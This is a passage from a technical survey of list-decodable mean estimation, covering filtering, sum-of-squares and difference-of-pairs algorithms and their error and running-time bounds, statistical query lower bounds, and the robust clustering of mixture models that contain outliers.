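Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau (2020), in *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time*, search for one candidate at a time, remove a group of points, and search again. To judge a location ν, their algorithm weights the data points to pick out about αn that are as tightly grouped around ν as possible. It measures tightness by the sum of the 1/α largest eigenvalues of a matrix like the covariance matrix but centered at ν. Choosing the weights to minimize this sum is a convex problem, so the algorithm can compute the minimum for any given ν.

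Ideally, the cost would be roughly the squared distance from ν to μ, so the algorithm could approach μ by lowering the cost. But no function of the data can always measure that distance, because nobody can tell from the data which group is honest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that when ν is far from μ, either the cost is between 0.4 and 1.1 times the squared distance, or the group contains so few honest points that the algorithm can safely remove much of it, or both.

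The search for lower cost also uses a subspace of order 1/α dimensions. The algorithm projects the data onto the directions with the largest eigenvalues, tries a few random projected points as the next ν, and moves to the best one if it at least halves the cost. Since the initial cost is of order dσ², the search takes about log d moves. When the algorithm stops making progress, it adds ν to the list and removes part of the group around it.

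At least one of the candidates must be close to μ. At α = 0.1, the points start with a total weight of 20, of which the honest points have 2. Each removal takes at least 0.5, so no weight is left after 40 removals. If a candidate is far from μ, at most a fraction α/2 of the weight removed with it comes from honest points, as in the first round of SIFT. If all the candidates were far from μ, the removals would therefore take at most 1 unit of honest weight in total, and at least 1 unit would remain, which contradicts the fact that no weight is left.

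The error is of the optimal order σ/√α, and for fixed α the running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the data set. But the running time grows as α shrinks, because removing groups one by one means repeating a computation in about 1/α dimensions up to order 1/α times, and the convex solver adds further factors of 1/α.

### Error, list length and running time

SIFT finds the candidates for all groups together in its last step, but in the worst case each round removes only one point. Each round finds the k directions of largest variance by principal component analysis (k-PCA), which takes time of order ndk up to logarithmic factors. With n rounds, the total time is of order n²d/α.

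A faster version, FastSIFT, scores points using directions that had large variance in the current or earlier rounds, so it can act against many bad points at once. After at most about log d rounds, the total weight has halved, the sum of the k largest variances has halved, or the largest variance has become several times the k-th largest. In the last case, the algorithm sets k directions aside and continues in the others. Each outcome can occur only a logarithmic number of times.

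The directions set aside form a subspace of about 1/α dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor. FastSIFT then runs the original SIFT in this subspace on a separate sample of about 1/α² points, which takes time of order 1/α⁶. A variant saves this time by choosing random points in the subspace directly instead, but the additional dimensions raise the error by a factor of about √log(1/α). The 2020 version of the paper gives both options, while the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives only the larger error.

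The table compares these methods with the first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, by Charikar and colleagues. All of them need about d/α data points, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The last column gives the number of steps for d = 10,000, α = 0.1 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of the error | Final list length | Order of the running time | Example |
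|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | σ√(log(1/α)/α) | Order 1/α | Polynomial, but impractically high | – |
| Multifilter (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | σ log(1/α)/√α | Order 1/α | n²d/α² | 10¹⁶ |
| Removing groups (Cherapanamjeri and colleagues) | σ/√α | Order 1/α | nd/α^C, with C at least 6 | At least 10¹⁵ |
| SIFT, with a shortened list | σ/√α | Order 1/α | n²d/α | 10¹⁵ |
| FastSIFT | σ/√α | At most 2/α | nd/α + 1/α⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
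| FastSIFT with random points | σ√(log(1/α)/α) | At most 2/α | nd/α | 10¹⁰ |

"Nearly linear" can be misleading when α is small. With α = 0.01 and a million data points, the formula for removing groups gives at least 10²² steps, compared with 10²⁰ for the multifilter, whose time grows with n². The exponent of at least 6 comes from *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*, which suggests that a tighter analysis could lower it to about 4.

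Including the logarithmic factors reduces FastSIFT's advantage in the example from 100,000 times to about three times. For a failure probability of 1%, these factors multiply to about 500,000 in FastSIFT's bound but only about 14 in SIFT's. These are worst-case bounds, and both algorithms may need much less time on ordinary data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard expect the multifilter to need far fewer than n rounds in practice, because filters for data with a bad minority did so in experiments.

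The proven error bounds differ even more. At α = 0.1, SIFT's bound before shortening the list is 14.8σ. FastSIFT's bound with its final list of 20 is 103σ, about the distance from μ to a random honest point in 10,000 dimensions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' proof uses a limit of 2,000σ/√α, or about 6,300σ. These large constants probably come from simplifying the proofs, but they mean the theorems alone do not show which method would be most accurate on a real data set.

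A running time of nd/α matches that of one k-PCA computation, up to logarithmic factors. The fastest known method for sorting data into k well-separated groups took about the same time, so a faster algorithm for list-decodable mean estimation would also have improved on that method. The following year, *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) examined whether the factor 1/α was necessary.

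## Higher moments: better accuracy for Gaussian data at a higher cost

Ignoring constant factors, the fast filters' error rate of σ/√α is 10σ at α = 0.01, while the best possible rate on Gaussian data is 2.1σ. No algorithm can close this gap using only the mean and the variances.

The flat-sheet attack from the section on resilience shows why. At α = 0.01, the adversary can place its sheet of bad points 10σ from μ along a direction v. The variance along v is then exactly σ², as in a clean sample, but the average of the data is 9.9σ from μ.

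An algorithm can detect the attack by averaging fourth powers. In a clean Gaussian sample, the fourth power of a point's distance from the mean along v averages 3σ⁴. In the attack, the honest points alone contribute at least 0.01 × (9.9σ)⁴, or about 96σ⁴, to this average. The adversary cannot cancel this contribution, because fourth powers are never negative.

### From a moment bound to an error bound

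Let σ = 1 and let m be the mean of the data. For a unit vector v, the 2t-th moment along v is the average of (v·(x − m))^(2t) over the data points x. Suppose this moment is at most M for every v. Let δ be the distance from m to the mean of the honest points, and take v to be the direction from m to that mean.

1. Measured from m, the honest points have an average position of δ along v.
2. The 2t-th power curves upwards, so its average over the honest points is at least δ^2t.
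3. The honest points are a fraction α of the data, so they contribute at least αδ^2t to the moment.
4. The moment is at most M, so δ is at most (M/α)^(1/2t).

With t = 1 and M = 1, the bound is the usual 1/√α. For a standard Gaussian, M is 3 at t = 2 (the fourth moment) and 105 at t = 4 (the eighth). At α = 0.01, the bound therefore falls from 10σ for t = 1 to 4.2σ for t = 2 and 3.2σ for t = 4. It reaches its minimum of 3.1σ at t = 5 and then rises, because Gaussian moments grow quickly with t. In general, the best t is about log(1/α), which gives a bound of order √(log(1/α)).

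To use this bound, an algorithm must check the moment in every direction. For variance, it only has to compute the largest eigenvalue. For fourth and higher moments, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, note that even approximating the largest value over all directions is probably hard in the worst case. The known algorithms therefore use a stricter check that they can compute efficiently.

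### The polynomial multifilter

The 2017 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues searches over polynomials instead of directions. It assumes that the honest points come from a spherical Gaussian with known variance. After a rough split of the data into at most 1/α sets, each with a diameter of order √d, it treats every set as follows:

1. Compute the mean m of the set. For each point x, evaluate all Hermite polynomials of degree t in the coordinates of x − m, scaled so that each has an average square of one over a standard Gaussian.
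2. Compute the matrix of average products of these values, and find its largest eigenvalue λ and the polynomial p that belongs to it.
3. If λ is small enough, return m as a candidate.
4. Otherwise, use the values of p to remove points or to split the set in two, and start again with each resulting set.

For t = 1, the polynomials are the coordinates and the matrix is the covariance matrix. For d = 100, the matrix has 5,050 rows when t = 2, which an ordinary computer can handle, and 4.4 million rows when t = 4.

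A variant of the moment calculation justifies accepting m when λ is small. Let v be the unit vector pointing from m to μ. The degree-t Hermite polynomial of v·(x − m) has an average square of t! over a standard Gaussian, so its average square over the data is at most t!λ. The polynomial averages δ^t over the honest points, so they contribute at least αδ^(2t) to the average square. Therefore, δ is at most (t!λ/α)^(1/(2t)). If the algorithm could always bring λ down to 1, the error at α = 0.01 would be at most 3.8σ for t = 2 and 2.6σ for t = 4.

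Step 4 is harder than in a filter based on variance, because the variance of p over the honest points can depend on the unknown μ. It does not when t = 1, but when t = 2, a typical p is ((v·(x − m))² − 1)/√2, and its variance over the honest points is 1 + 2δ². A large variance can therefore mean either that there are bad points far out or that m is a poor estimate of μ. In the second case, a filter that assumed a variance of 1 could delete honest points.

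Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this by first checking how much the variance depends on μ. They write the variance over the honest points in terms of squares of other polynomials, evaluated at μ − m. They then turn each polynomial into a function r that takes up to t separate points and is linear in each. In the example, a quadratic xᵀAx becomes x₁ᵀAx₂. If we take independent honest points, subtract m from each and apply r, the average result is exactly the polynomial's value at μ − m, which the algorithm has to limit.

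The algorithm fills the places in r with random data points, one at a time. After each one, it checks whether the remaining function is often much larger than it should be for Gaussian data. If it is, the data must have an abnormally large spread along some ordinary direction, and a multifilter in that direction can remove points or split the set. If many trials turn up no such large values, then very probably at least one trial used only honest points and still gave a moderate value, so the variance of p over the honest points cannot be too large. At α = 0.01, four random points are all honest only once in 10⁸ trials, so the running time contains a factor of order (1/α)^t.

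Once the algorithm has limited this variance, it can treat the values of p much like positions along a line. Nearly all the honest values lie in an interval whose length is of order log(1/α)^(t/2). If a slightly longer interval contains nearly all the data, the algorithm removes points far outside it. Otherwise it forms two overlapping subsets. Their squared sizes obey the same limit as in the later multifilter for bounded covariance, which limits the number of subsets. A final step shortens the list to order 1/α candidates.

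The error of the best candidate is of order

α^(−1/2t) · √t · (t + log(1/α)) · log²(2 + log(1/α)).

The factors after α^(−1/2t) come mostly from how large λ may be when the algorithm stops, and they greatly increase the bound. With the unknown constant set to one, the formula at α = 0.01 gives 200σ for t = 1, 105σ for t = 2 and 109σ for t = 4. For t = 2, it falls below 1/√α only when α is less than about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The theorem shows how slowly the error can grow as α shrinks, but at a realistic α it does not guarantee any improvement over variance-based filters.

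When t is of order log(1/α), the error is of order log^1.5(1/α), up to smaller factors, and the running time is (d/α)^O(log(1/α)). Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that the method may be practical for small t, since it needs only eigenvalue computations.

### Certificates of bounded moments

The polynomial multifilter relies on the exact moments of a Gaussian. In 2018, Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer, and separately Hopkins and Li, published sum-of-squares algorithms that need only a certified upper bound on the moments.

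A certificate that the 2t-th moment is at most B^2t in every direction is a way of writing the polynomial

B^2t ‖v‖^2t − average of (v·(x − μ))^2t

as a sum of squares of polynomials in v. A sum of squares is never negative, so this proves the moment bound for all directions at once.

For example, suppose each of the d coordinates of x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average of (v·x)⁴ is then 3‖v‖⁴ − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). Subtracting this from 3‖v‖⁴ leaves 2(v₁²)² + … + 2(v_d²)², which is a sum of squares and so certifies that the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction.

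A computer can search for a certificate by solving a convex program with a matrix of about d^t rows. The search can fail even when the moments are bounded, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

The certificate turns the overlap argument into an algorithm. The argument is that two sets with bounded moments have similar means if they share enough points, because both means are close to the mean of the shared part. Take a set of N points with mean μ, and mark the shared points with variables wᵢ. The equation wᵢ² = wᵢ forces each variable to be 0 or 1. If the shared points are a fraction β of the set, Hölder's inequality gives

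((1/N) Σ wᵢ v·(xᵢ − μ))^2t ≤ β^(2t−1) · (1/N) Σ (v·(xᵢ − μ))^2t.

The left side is (β times the shift along v)^(2t), and the last factor is at most B^(2t) for a unit vector v. The mean of the shared points is therefore within B/β^(1/(2t)) of μ. Every step is an inequality between polynomials in w and v. Hölder's inequality has a sum-of-squares proof, and the certificate includes one for the bound on the last factor.

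The convex program avoids trying all subsets of the data by looking for a table of numbers to stand in for the averages of products such as w₁w₂ or w₁w₂w₃ under a random choice of w. It requires that the average of 1 is 1, that the constraints hold, and that the average of any squared polynomial is not negative. Researchers call such a table a pseudo-expectation because no actual random choice of w has to produce it. Any inequality with a sum-of-squares proof of low enough degree still holds for the table, so the bound on the distance between the means applies to the program's solution as well as to real subsets.

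When most of the data is bad, the solution can mix several groups, and the algorithm has to separate them. According to *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022), Kothari and Steinhardt's method for this has to solve a complicated optimisation problem in each filtering step. The error after filtering still grows with the length of μ, so the method needs another round of clustering to reduce the error.

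Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) state that the sum-of-squares method returns order 1/α candidates with an error of order σ√(2t)·α^(−1/2t). The number of data points n must be at least a polynomial in d^2t and 1/α, and the running time is nd raised to a power polynomial in t.

The table compares the errors at α = 0.01, with all unspecified constants set to one. The last column is the number of data points in the 2017 theorem, of order t!²d^4t/α⁷, for d = 100.

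| t | Highest moment | Limit from Gaussian moments | Sum-of-squares method | Polynomial multifilter | Points for the multifilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 10σ | 14σ | 200σ | 10²² |
| 2 | Fourth | 4.2σ | 6.3σ | 105σ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 4 | Eighth | 3.2σ | 5.0σ | 109σ | 6 × 10⁴⁸ |

The numbers of points are probably far larger than necessary, because they come from a general bound on how many points make the sample accurate for every polynomial of degree up to 2t. Even so, moving to fourth moments gives most of the gain in accuracy, while each increase in t multiplies the resources needed.

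### Subtracting pairs of points

The unknown mean μ causes difficulty for both the multifilter and the earlier sum-of-squares methods. The difference-of-pairs filter of 2022 removes μ from the problem by taking differences between points. If x and y are independent honest points, x − y has mean zero whatever the value of μ. For Gaussian data, the difference is also Gaussian, with variance 2σ² in every direction. The algorithm can therefore measure moments around a known centre, zero.

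In the last section, an honest cloud far from the average of the data could have the highest scores, so SIFT had to combine many directions before it could safely remove anything. Honest differences always lie around zero, so the filter can work with one direction at a time:

1. Form the differences between pairs of data points. About a fraction α² of them are differences between two honest points.
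2. Look for a direction v in which the average of (v·z)^2t over all differences z is much larger than it can be over the honest ones.
3. Delete differences at random, with probability proportional to (v·z)^2t, and repeat until no such direction remains.

At α = 0.01, one difference in 10,000 is honest at the start. If the average score of all differences is ten times that of the honest ones, only one deletion in 100,000 removes an honest difference. The honest share therefore tends to rise.

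Step 2 would again require searching over all directions, so the algorithm looks for a certificate instead. If the remaining differences have no certificate, the convex program produces a non-negative polynomial whose average over them is much larger than its average over any set with certified moments. The filter then uses this polynomial's values as scores.

The surviving differences do not directly give a mean. If the data consist of many distant clouds, differences within a decoy cloud look just like honest ones and also survive, so a final rounding step must group the points that belong together. Each run of the algorithm returns one candidate, which is accurate with probability of order α, and repeating it order 1/α times produces the list.

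The difference-of-pairs filter is simpler and faster than the earlier methods. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a running time polynomial in n·d^t, compared with n^t·d^t for Kothari and Steinhardt's algorithm. In a 2020 algorithm by Raghavendra and Yau, the exponent of d can be of order 1/α⁴, or 10⁸ at α = 0.01. For Gaussian data and t of order log(1/α), the filter also reaches the optimal rate σ√log(1/α), without the extra logarithmic factors of the 2017 multifilter. The number of data points and the running time are then quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows with log(1/α).

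### Sparse means

Diakonikolas and colleagues developed the difference-of-pairs filter mainly for sparse means, where at most k of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero and their positions are unknown. This happens, for example, when a treatment affects only a few of thousands of measured quantities. Not knowing the positions adds only a little uncertainty, so order k log d data points are enough to estimate the mean at a fixed α with unlimited computation.

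The filter now checks moments only in directions with at most k nonzero coordinates. This controls the error of the estimated mean in each of these directions, but not the total error over all d coordinates. Setting all but the k largest entries of the estimate to zero removes the many small errors in the other entries.

The required number of data points is (tk log d)^O(t)/α for distributions with suitable certificates and light enough tails in each coordinate. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 92. Its fourth power is about 7 × 10⁷, while the fourth power of d is 10¹⁶. This comparison ignores the factor t and the constant in the exponent, but it shows how much sparsity can reduce the number of data points. The running time still contains d^t, because the program includes products of all the coordinates.

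### Which distributions have certificates

Until 2024, a major limitation of the sum-of-squares method was that certificates were known to exist only for special families of distributions, such as those with independent coordinates, those that look the same in every direction, and those that satisfy a Poincaré inequality. Many distributions with equally light tails were not covered.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2024 that every subgaussian distribution has certificates for all even moments. A distribution is subgaussian if its tails in every direction are at least as light as a Gaussian's, up to a constant scale. The certified moment bounds match the usual ones up to a constant factor in scale, so the error barely increases.

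The result was unexpected because the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproven assumption in complexity theory, implies that for any fixed order, some distributions have moments as small as a Gaussian's up to that order but no useful certificate even for the fourth moment. The theorem does not contradict this, because subgaussian distributions have bounds on moments of every order. The proof uses these bounds only up to order d times some logarithmic factors.

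The proof shows that the certificates exist without constructing them. A certificate can fail to exist only if some pseudo-expectation over v makes the average of (v·x)^2t too large relative to that of ‖v‖^2t. Earlier work had ruled this out for Gaussian data. To extend the result to subgaussian data, the proof uses a theorem by Michel Talagrand, which shows that the largest value a fixed set of linear functions takes on random data is, on average, at most a constant times as large for subgaussian data as for Gaussian data.

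Talagrand's comparison fails for general polynomials, and (v·x)^(2t) is not linear in x. The key step is to introduce an extra variable for each data point. Just as the length of a vector equals its largest inner product with a unit vector, the average of 2t-th powers can be written as a maximum over these variables. Each data point then appears only linearly, so the comparison with Gaussian data applies.

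For list-decodable mean estimation, the theorem extends the error bound of order α^(−1/2t) to all subgaussian data, for which polynomial-time methods had not done better than 1/√α. It similarly extends the results for sparse means. When only a minority fraction η of the data is bad, the error drops from order √η to order η^(1−1/2t) for fixed t. At η = 0.01 and t = 2, this is 0.03σ instead of 0.1σ, ignoring constants.

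The theorem does not cover subexponential distributions, whose tails are somewhat heavier. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether these distributions always have certificates even for the fourth moment. The theorem also does not make list-decodable linear regression possible for all subgaussian data, because that problem needs additional conditions on the distribution.

### Evidence that the cost is unavoidable

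For all of these methods, better accuracy requires resources that grow as a power of d, and that power increases with t. The 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives a statistical query lower bound, which is evidence that this growth is necessary. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only through approximate averages. It chooses a function and receives the function's average with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. Estimating an average this accurately takes about 1/τ² random data points, so a very small tolerance corresponds to a large sample.

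In the hard case, the data are Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where the honest points are centered at a distance of order α^(−1/2t) from the origin. The bad points follow the moment-matching construction from the section on accuracy, so all moments of the data up to order 2t match those of a standard Gaussian. As in the lower bound for a bad minority, the hidden direction could be any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and each query can rule out only a small share of them.

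To reach an error of order α^(−1/2t) without an exponentially long list, a statistical query algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or at least one query with a tolerance of

2^O((1/α)^(1/t)) · d^(−Ω(t)),

where Ω(t) means at least a constant times t. For fixed α, the second option corresponds to a sample of d^Ω(t) points. The first factor weakens the bound when d is moderate. At α = 0.01, with the constant in its exponent set to one, it is about 10³⁰ for t = 1, 1,000 for t = 2 and 9 for t = 4. The bound therefore has little force for t = 1, where fast algorithms exist anyway, and becomes meaningful at higher accuracy.

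For sparse means, Diakonikolas and colleagues derive a similar bound with k in place of d, so an efficient algorithm probably needs k^Ω(t) data points. They also extend the bound to tests based on low-degree polynomials, another broad class of algorithms.

These bounds concern computation, since for fixed α about d data points contain enough information to achieve the optimal error. With d = 10,000, an algorithm with unlimited time could use a constant multiple of 10,000 points, while one that needs on the order of d⁴ points would need on the order of 10¹⁶. When only a minority of the data is bad, this gap is largely absent for Gaussian data, but Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that it exists for general subgaussian data. When most of the data is bad, the gap appears for Gaussian data too.

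The evidence does not prove that no fast algorithm exists, because some efficient methods do not fit the statistical query model. The best-known example is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations exactly. The bounds also do not determine the constant in the exponent, so an algorithm might need far fewer points than the d^(4t) in the 2017 theorem. It may also be possible to avoid large convex programs. For subgaussian data with a minority of bad points, Diakonikolas and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could reach an error of order η^(3/4) with about d² points, in time nearly proportional to the size of the data set.

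## Finding every group in a mixture that contains bad data

A list-decodable algorithm returns a list of many candidates to get one close to a single mean. If the data come from several groups, the same list can include an estimate of every group's mean. In a mixture of k groups, each data point is drawn from one of k distributions, and each group has its own mean and share of the data. Such data are common in genetics and astronomy, where finding the group means can itself be the aim.

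Charikar and colleagues treat one group as the honest data and all the others as bad. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size. With α = 0.1, the algorithm returns a list containing a candidate close to the mean of whichever group we call honest. The data and the list are the same whichever group we choose, so the list must contain a candidate close to every group's mean. The only drawback is that the failure probability can be up to ten times as large. If the groups differ in size, we set α to the smallest group's share of the data, and the larger groups then have more points than the guarantee requires.

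This algorithm ignores a lot of information, because it doesn't use the fact that the other 90% of the data also form well-behaved groups. Charikar and colleagues were surprised by how little this worsens the results.

### How far apart the groups must be

Sorting the points accurately into groups requires means that are far enough apart, even when the means are known. If two Gaussian groups of equal size have means σ apart, someone who knows both means exactly will still put 31% of the points in the wrong group.

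A simple method is to assign each point to the nearest candidate. Suppose two groups have means a distance D apart, and each mean has a candidate within r of it. As in the tournament with trusted points, a point from one group is nearer to the other group's candidate only if its noise along the line through the two candidates exceeds the margin D/2 − r. Under bounded covariance, at most one point in 1,000 has noise above 31.6σ in a given direction. With ten groups, each point faces nine comparisons, so a margin of 31.6σ misplaces fewer than 1% of points. The proof with disjoint groups gives r = 12.6σ, so this margin needs D to be about 88σ. For Gaussian groups, r is 4.7σ and a margin of 3σ gives about the same accuracy, so a D of about 15σ is enough.

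The list can have up to 20 candidates for ten groups. When the data is clean and the groups are this far apart, we can merge candidates that lie close together and drop those with few points near them.

Under bounded covariance, the margin has to grow like σ√k, because each point goes through k − 1 comparisons. No method can avoid this, since a group with variance σ² can have a fraction 1/k of its points at a distance of σ√k from its mean. If k groups have such points in the same place, together they are as numerous as a whole group.

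The method of Charikar and colleagues finds every group if the group means are separated by order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, even if the data also contain bad points that belong to no group. For k equal groups, α is at most 1/k, and at α = 1/k the required separation is of order σ√k, which is 10σ for k = 100, ignoring constants. The best efficient methods of the time needed the same separation even with few or no bad points. The comparison is less favourable for unequal groups. If the smallest of five groups has 1% of the data, σ/√α is 10σ, while σ√k is only 2.2σ.

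Charikar and colleagues state this result for bounded covariance, but according to *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, their clustering method needs subgaussian groups and returns more than 2k clusters, so it can split real groups. Earlier methods for clean data also needed subgaussian groups to reach a separation of σ√k. For bounded covariance, they needed a separation of order σk, or 100σ at k = 100.

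For spherical Gaussians, using higher moments reduces the required separation as well as the error. The algorithms by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, by Hopkins and Li, and by Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer all use this approach. With α = 1/k, an error of order σ√(2t)·α^(−1/2t) grows only like k^(1/2t) for fixed t. Polynomial time is therefore enough when the separation is any fixed small power of k, and quasi-polynomial time is enough when it is of order σ√log k. At k = 10,000, √k is 100 and √log k is 3.0. The data and computation required grow steeply as higher moments are used, as described in the last section.

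### Clustering in almost linear time

For two decades, the fastest way to cluster well-separated groups began with k-PCA. The k directions of largest variance span a subspace that nearly contains all the group means, and within this subspace nearby points are easy to group. This takes time of order ndk, which is k times the size of the data set. Image collections can have thousands of classes, so the factor k can make clustering impractical.

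*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time* removes this factor by first solving the more general problem of list-decodable mean estimation. It builds on the earlier multifilter, which works with one direction at a time and needs a great many rounds in the worst case, because a single bad point can determine the direction of largest variance. The new version uses ideas from matrix multiplicative weights, which gives every direction a weight that rises steeply with its variance. This lets the algorithm make progress in many directions at once while still using one-dimensional projections.

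The list length and error rate match those of the earlier multifilter, but the running time is of order n^(1+c)·d for any fixed c > 0. A second fast step uses the list to sort the points into groups. Given at least order dk points from k equal groups with bounded covariance, the method places 99% of the points correctly if the means are σ√k apart, up to logarithmic factors.

With d = 10,000, k = 1,000 and n = 10⁷, k-PCA takes about 10¹⁴ steps. For c = 0.1, the new bound is about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, again ignoring constants, which can depend on c. If k is larger than d, the time becomes n^(1+c)·k. This bound may be hard to improve, since even comparing n points with k known centres seems to take nk steps.

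The method also tolerates bad points, but only up to a fraction proportional to the smallest group's share.

### When bad points outnumber the smallest group

*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai et al., 2024) studies the case where this limit fails. A fraction η of the data now belongs to no group, so η no longer equals 1 − α. Each group has a share w of the data. The algorithm is given only a lower bound α on these shares, not the shares themselves or η.

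The list now needs about k + η/α entries instead of k, where α is the smallest group's share of the data. As in the earlier example with K clouds, the adversary can make distant copies of the smallest group that look just like real groups, and it has enough bad points for about η/α of them. With seven groups, the smallest containing 2% of the data, and 12% bad points, the formula gives 13 entries.

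Plain list-decodable estimation still works on such mixtures, but Dmitriev and colleagues point out that it wastes information in two ways. It treats every group as if it were the size of the smallest, so the error for large groups is larger than necessary. It also treats the points of all other groups as bad, even when those groups are far away and easy to recognise. For spherical Gaussians, it estimates every group's mean with an error of order σ√log(1/α), using a list of order 1/α entries.

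Their own algorithm returns k plus order η/α entries. If the groups are at least order σ√log(1/α) apart, the error for a group with share w is of order

σ√log((w + η)/w),

apart from a tiny extra term. This is the error we would expect if someone had already removed all the other groups. If the bad points are at most about 0.1% as numerous as a group, that group's error falls further, to order ησ√log(1/η) for a group that makes up nearly all the data. The table compares the formulas with all constants set to one.

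| Mixture | Group | Plain list-decodable estimation | Dmitriev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 groups with shares from 2% to 30%, and 12% bad points | Share of 2% | 2.0σ | 1.4σ |
| Same mixture | Share of 30% | 2.0σ | 0.6σ |
| 1,000 equal groups, and as many bad points as in one group | Any | 2.6σ | 0.8σ |
| Two groups with 99.94% and 0.01%, and 0.05% bad points | Small group | 3.0σ | 1.3σ |
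| Same mixture | Large group | 3.0σ | 0.001σ |

The new method improves most on the last mixture. A filter designed for a minority of bad data would estimate the large group's mean accurately but miss the small group. Plain list-decodable estimation would find both groups, but its estimate for the large group would be poor and its list would have on the order of 10,000 entries, while the new method returns about seven. With 1,000 equal groups, the list has to be about as long as with the plain method, because nearly all of its entries correspond to real groups.

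### Isolating the groups

The algorithm has an outer stage, which divides the data into sets that contain at most one group each, and an inner stage, which estimates a mean within each set. The outer stage works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary list-decodable algorithm on all the data. At least one of its candidates is within order σ√log(1/α) of each group's mean.
2. Around each candidate, form a small set of the points within a distance R and a large set of the points within 3R, where R is also of order σ√log(1/α).
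3. Consider only candidates whose large set has at most twice as many points as their small set. Among these, choose the one with the most points in its small set.
4. Store the chosen candidate's large set, delete its small set from the data, and return to step 2.
5. If no candidate qualifies, store all the remaining points as one last set and stop.

In step 2, the algorithm measures a point's distance from a candidate only along the lines from that candidate to each of the others. The point counts as near if it is within R along every line. Ordinary distance would not work, because honest points are about σ√d from their own mean.

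Using two radii keeps the boundary from cutting a real group in two, which could happen with a single radius. Nearly all points of a group are within 2R of each other along the relevant lines, so if some of them are within R of a candidate, nearly all are within 3R. This means that the first time the algorithm deletes a substantial part of a group, it stores nearly the whole group. Because the means are separated, no other group has many points in the same set.

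The algorithm stores more points than it deletes, so it duplicates some points. The condition in step 3 limits the number of duplicates to the number of points deleted, and a more careful count shows that the stored sets contain only order ηn more points than the original data.

The last set cannot be too large either. If no candidate qualifies, the large set around every remaining group has more than twice as many points as the small one. The additional points must be bad, because that group is almost entirely in the small set and the other groups are too far away. Dmitriev and colleagues show that at least 40% of the remaining points are then bad, so at most 2.5ηn points remain.

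### Trying every possible share

Each stored set now contains at most one group, but the group's share of the set is unknown and cannot be inferred from the data, because a fake cloud may be larger than the real one. The inner stage therefore tries many evenly spaced shares, from the smallest allowed up to one third. For each share, it runs a list-decodable algorithm and labels the resulting candidates with that share.

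This produces far too many candidates, so the algorithm goes through them from the largest assumed share to the smallest. It discards a candidate if it is too close to one already kept, or if too few points lie near it to support the assumed share. Both tests use a larger distance for smaller shares, because estimates for smaller groups have larger errors. If a candidate is good and its assumed share is roughly right, the algorithm keeps either that candidate or an equally good one nearby.

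If a group makes up nearly all of its set, the algorithm can get a better estimate by switching to a method designed for data in which only a minority of points are bad. It runs this method repeatedly, assuming a larger fraction of honest points each time, and accepts each new estimate only if it agrees with the last one.

The inner stage also works alone on the whole data set, and it doesn't require the groups to be separated. The error for each group is then of order σ√log(1/w), which is still smaller for larger groups, but the list has order 1/α entries.

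### Limits on the error and the separation

For Gaussian groups, no method can reduce the error by more than a constant factor without a much longer list. The proof turns any method for mixtures into one for ordinary list-decodable estimation. Given a data set with a single honest group, the reduction adds k − 1 artificial Gaussian groups with known means, far away in an extra dimension. It then runs the mixture method and deletes the list entries near the known means. The remaining entries are a list for the original problem, so the lower bounds for that problem apply to them. If the dimension is high enough, a substantially smaller error would therefore require more additional entries than any fixed power of (w + η)/w.

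A separation of order σ√log(1/α) is also optimal for equal Gaussian groups. If the groups have moments like a Gaussian's only up to order t, the theorem requires a separation of order σ√t·(1/α)^(4/t), which Dmitriev and colleagues believe is larger than necessary. They report that the algorithm of Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer needs a separation that grows only as (1/α)^(2/t) when there are few bad points. At α = 0.01 and t = 8, the two factors are 10 and 3.2.

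The guarantees also depend on which list-decodable algorithm the method calls. Achieving the optimal error on Gaussian groups requires one of the quasi-polynomial methods from the last section.

### Experiments with artificial groups

Dmitriev and colleagues tested a simplified version on 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. The data had seven groups with shares from 2% to 30% and means at least 40 apart, in units where σ is about 1. The other 1,200 points were bad, and the experiments used three adversaries:

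- One placed three fake clouds around the smallest group, each with twice as many points as that group.
- Another placed three fake clouds in a line leading away from the smallest group, at distances of 10, 20 and 30, and stretched them along that line.
- The last drew bad points from a single broad Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as all the honest data together.

The experiments compared the new method with plain list-decodable estimation, k-means, a robust variant of k-means, and DBSCAN. The last three have no guarantee in this setting. The list-decodable estimation used α = 0.02 and was based on the 2021 multifilter, which the new method also used internally. K-means repeatedly assigns points to the nearest of k centres and recomputes the centres, while DBSCAN builds clusters from points with many close neighbours. The researchers ran every parameter setting 100 times and measured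 the error for the worst-estimated group at a fixed list length of 7 or 10. They also measured how long a list each method needed to match the new method's error.

The new method had smaller errors and shorter lists than plain list-decodable estimation and both versions of k-means. DBSCAN did about as well as the new method. The results were similar when the groups had heavy tails (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), although the internal algorithm was designed for Gaussian data.

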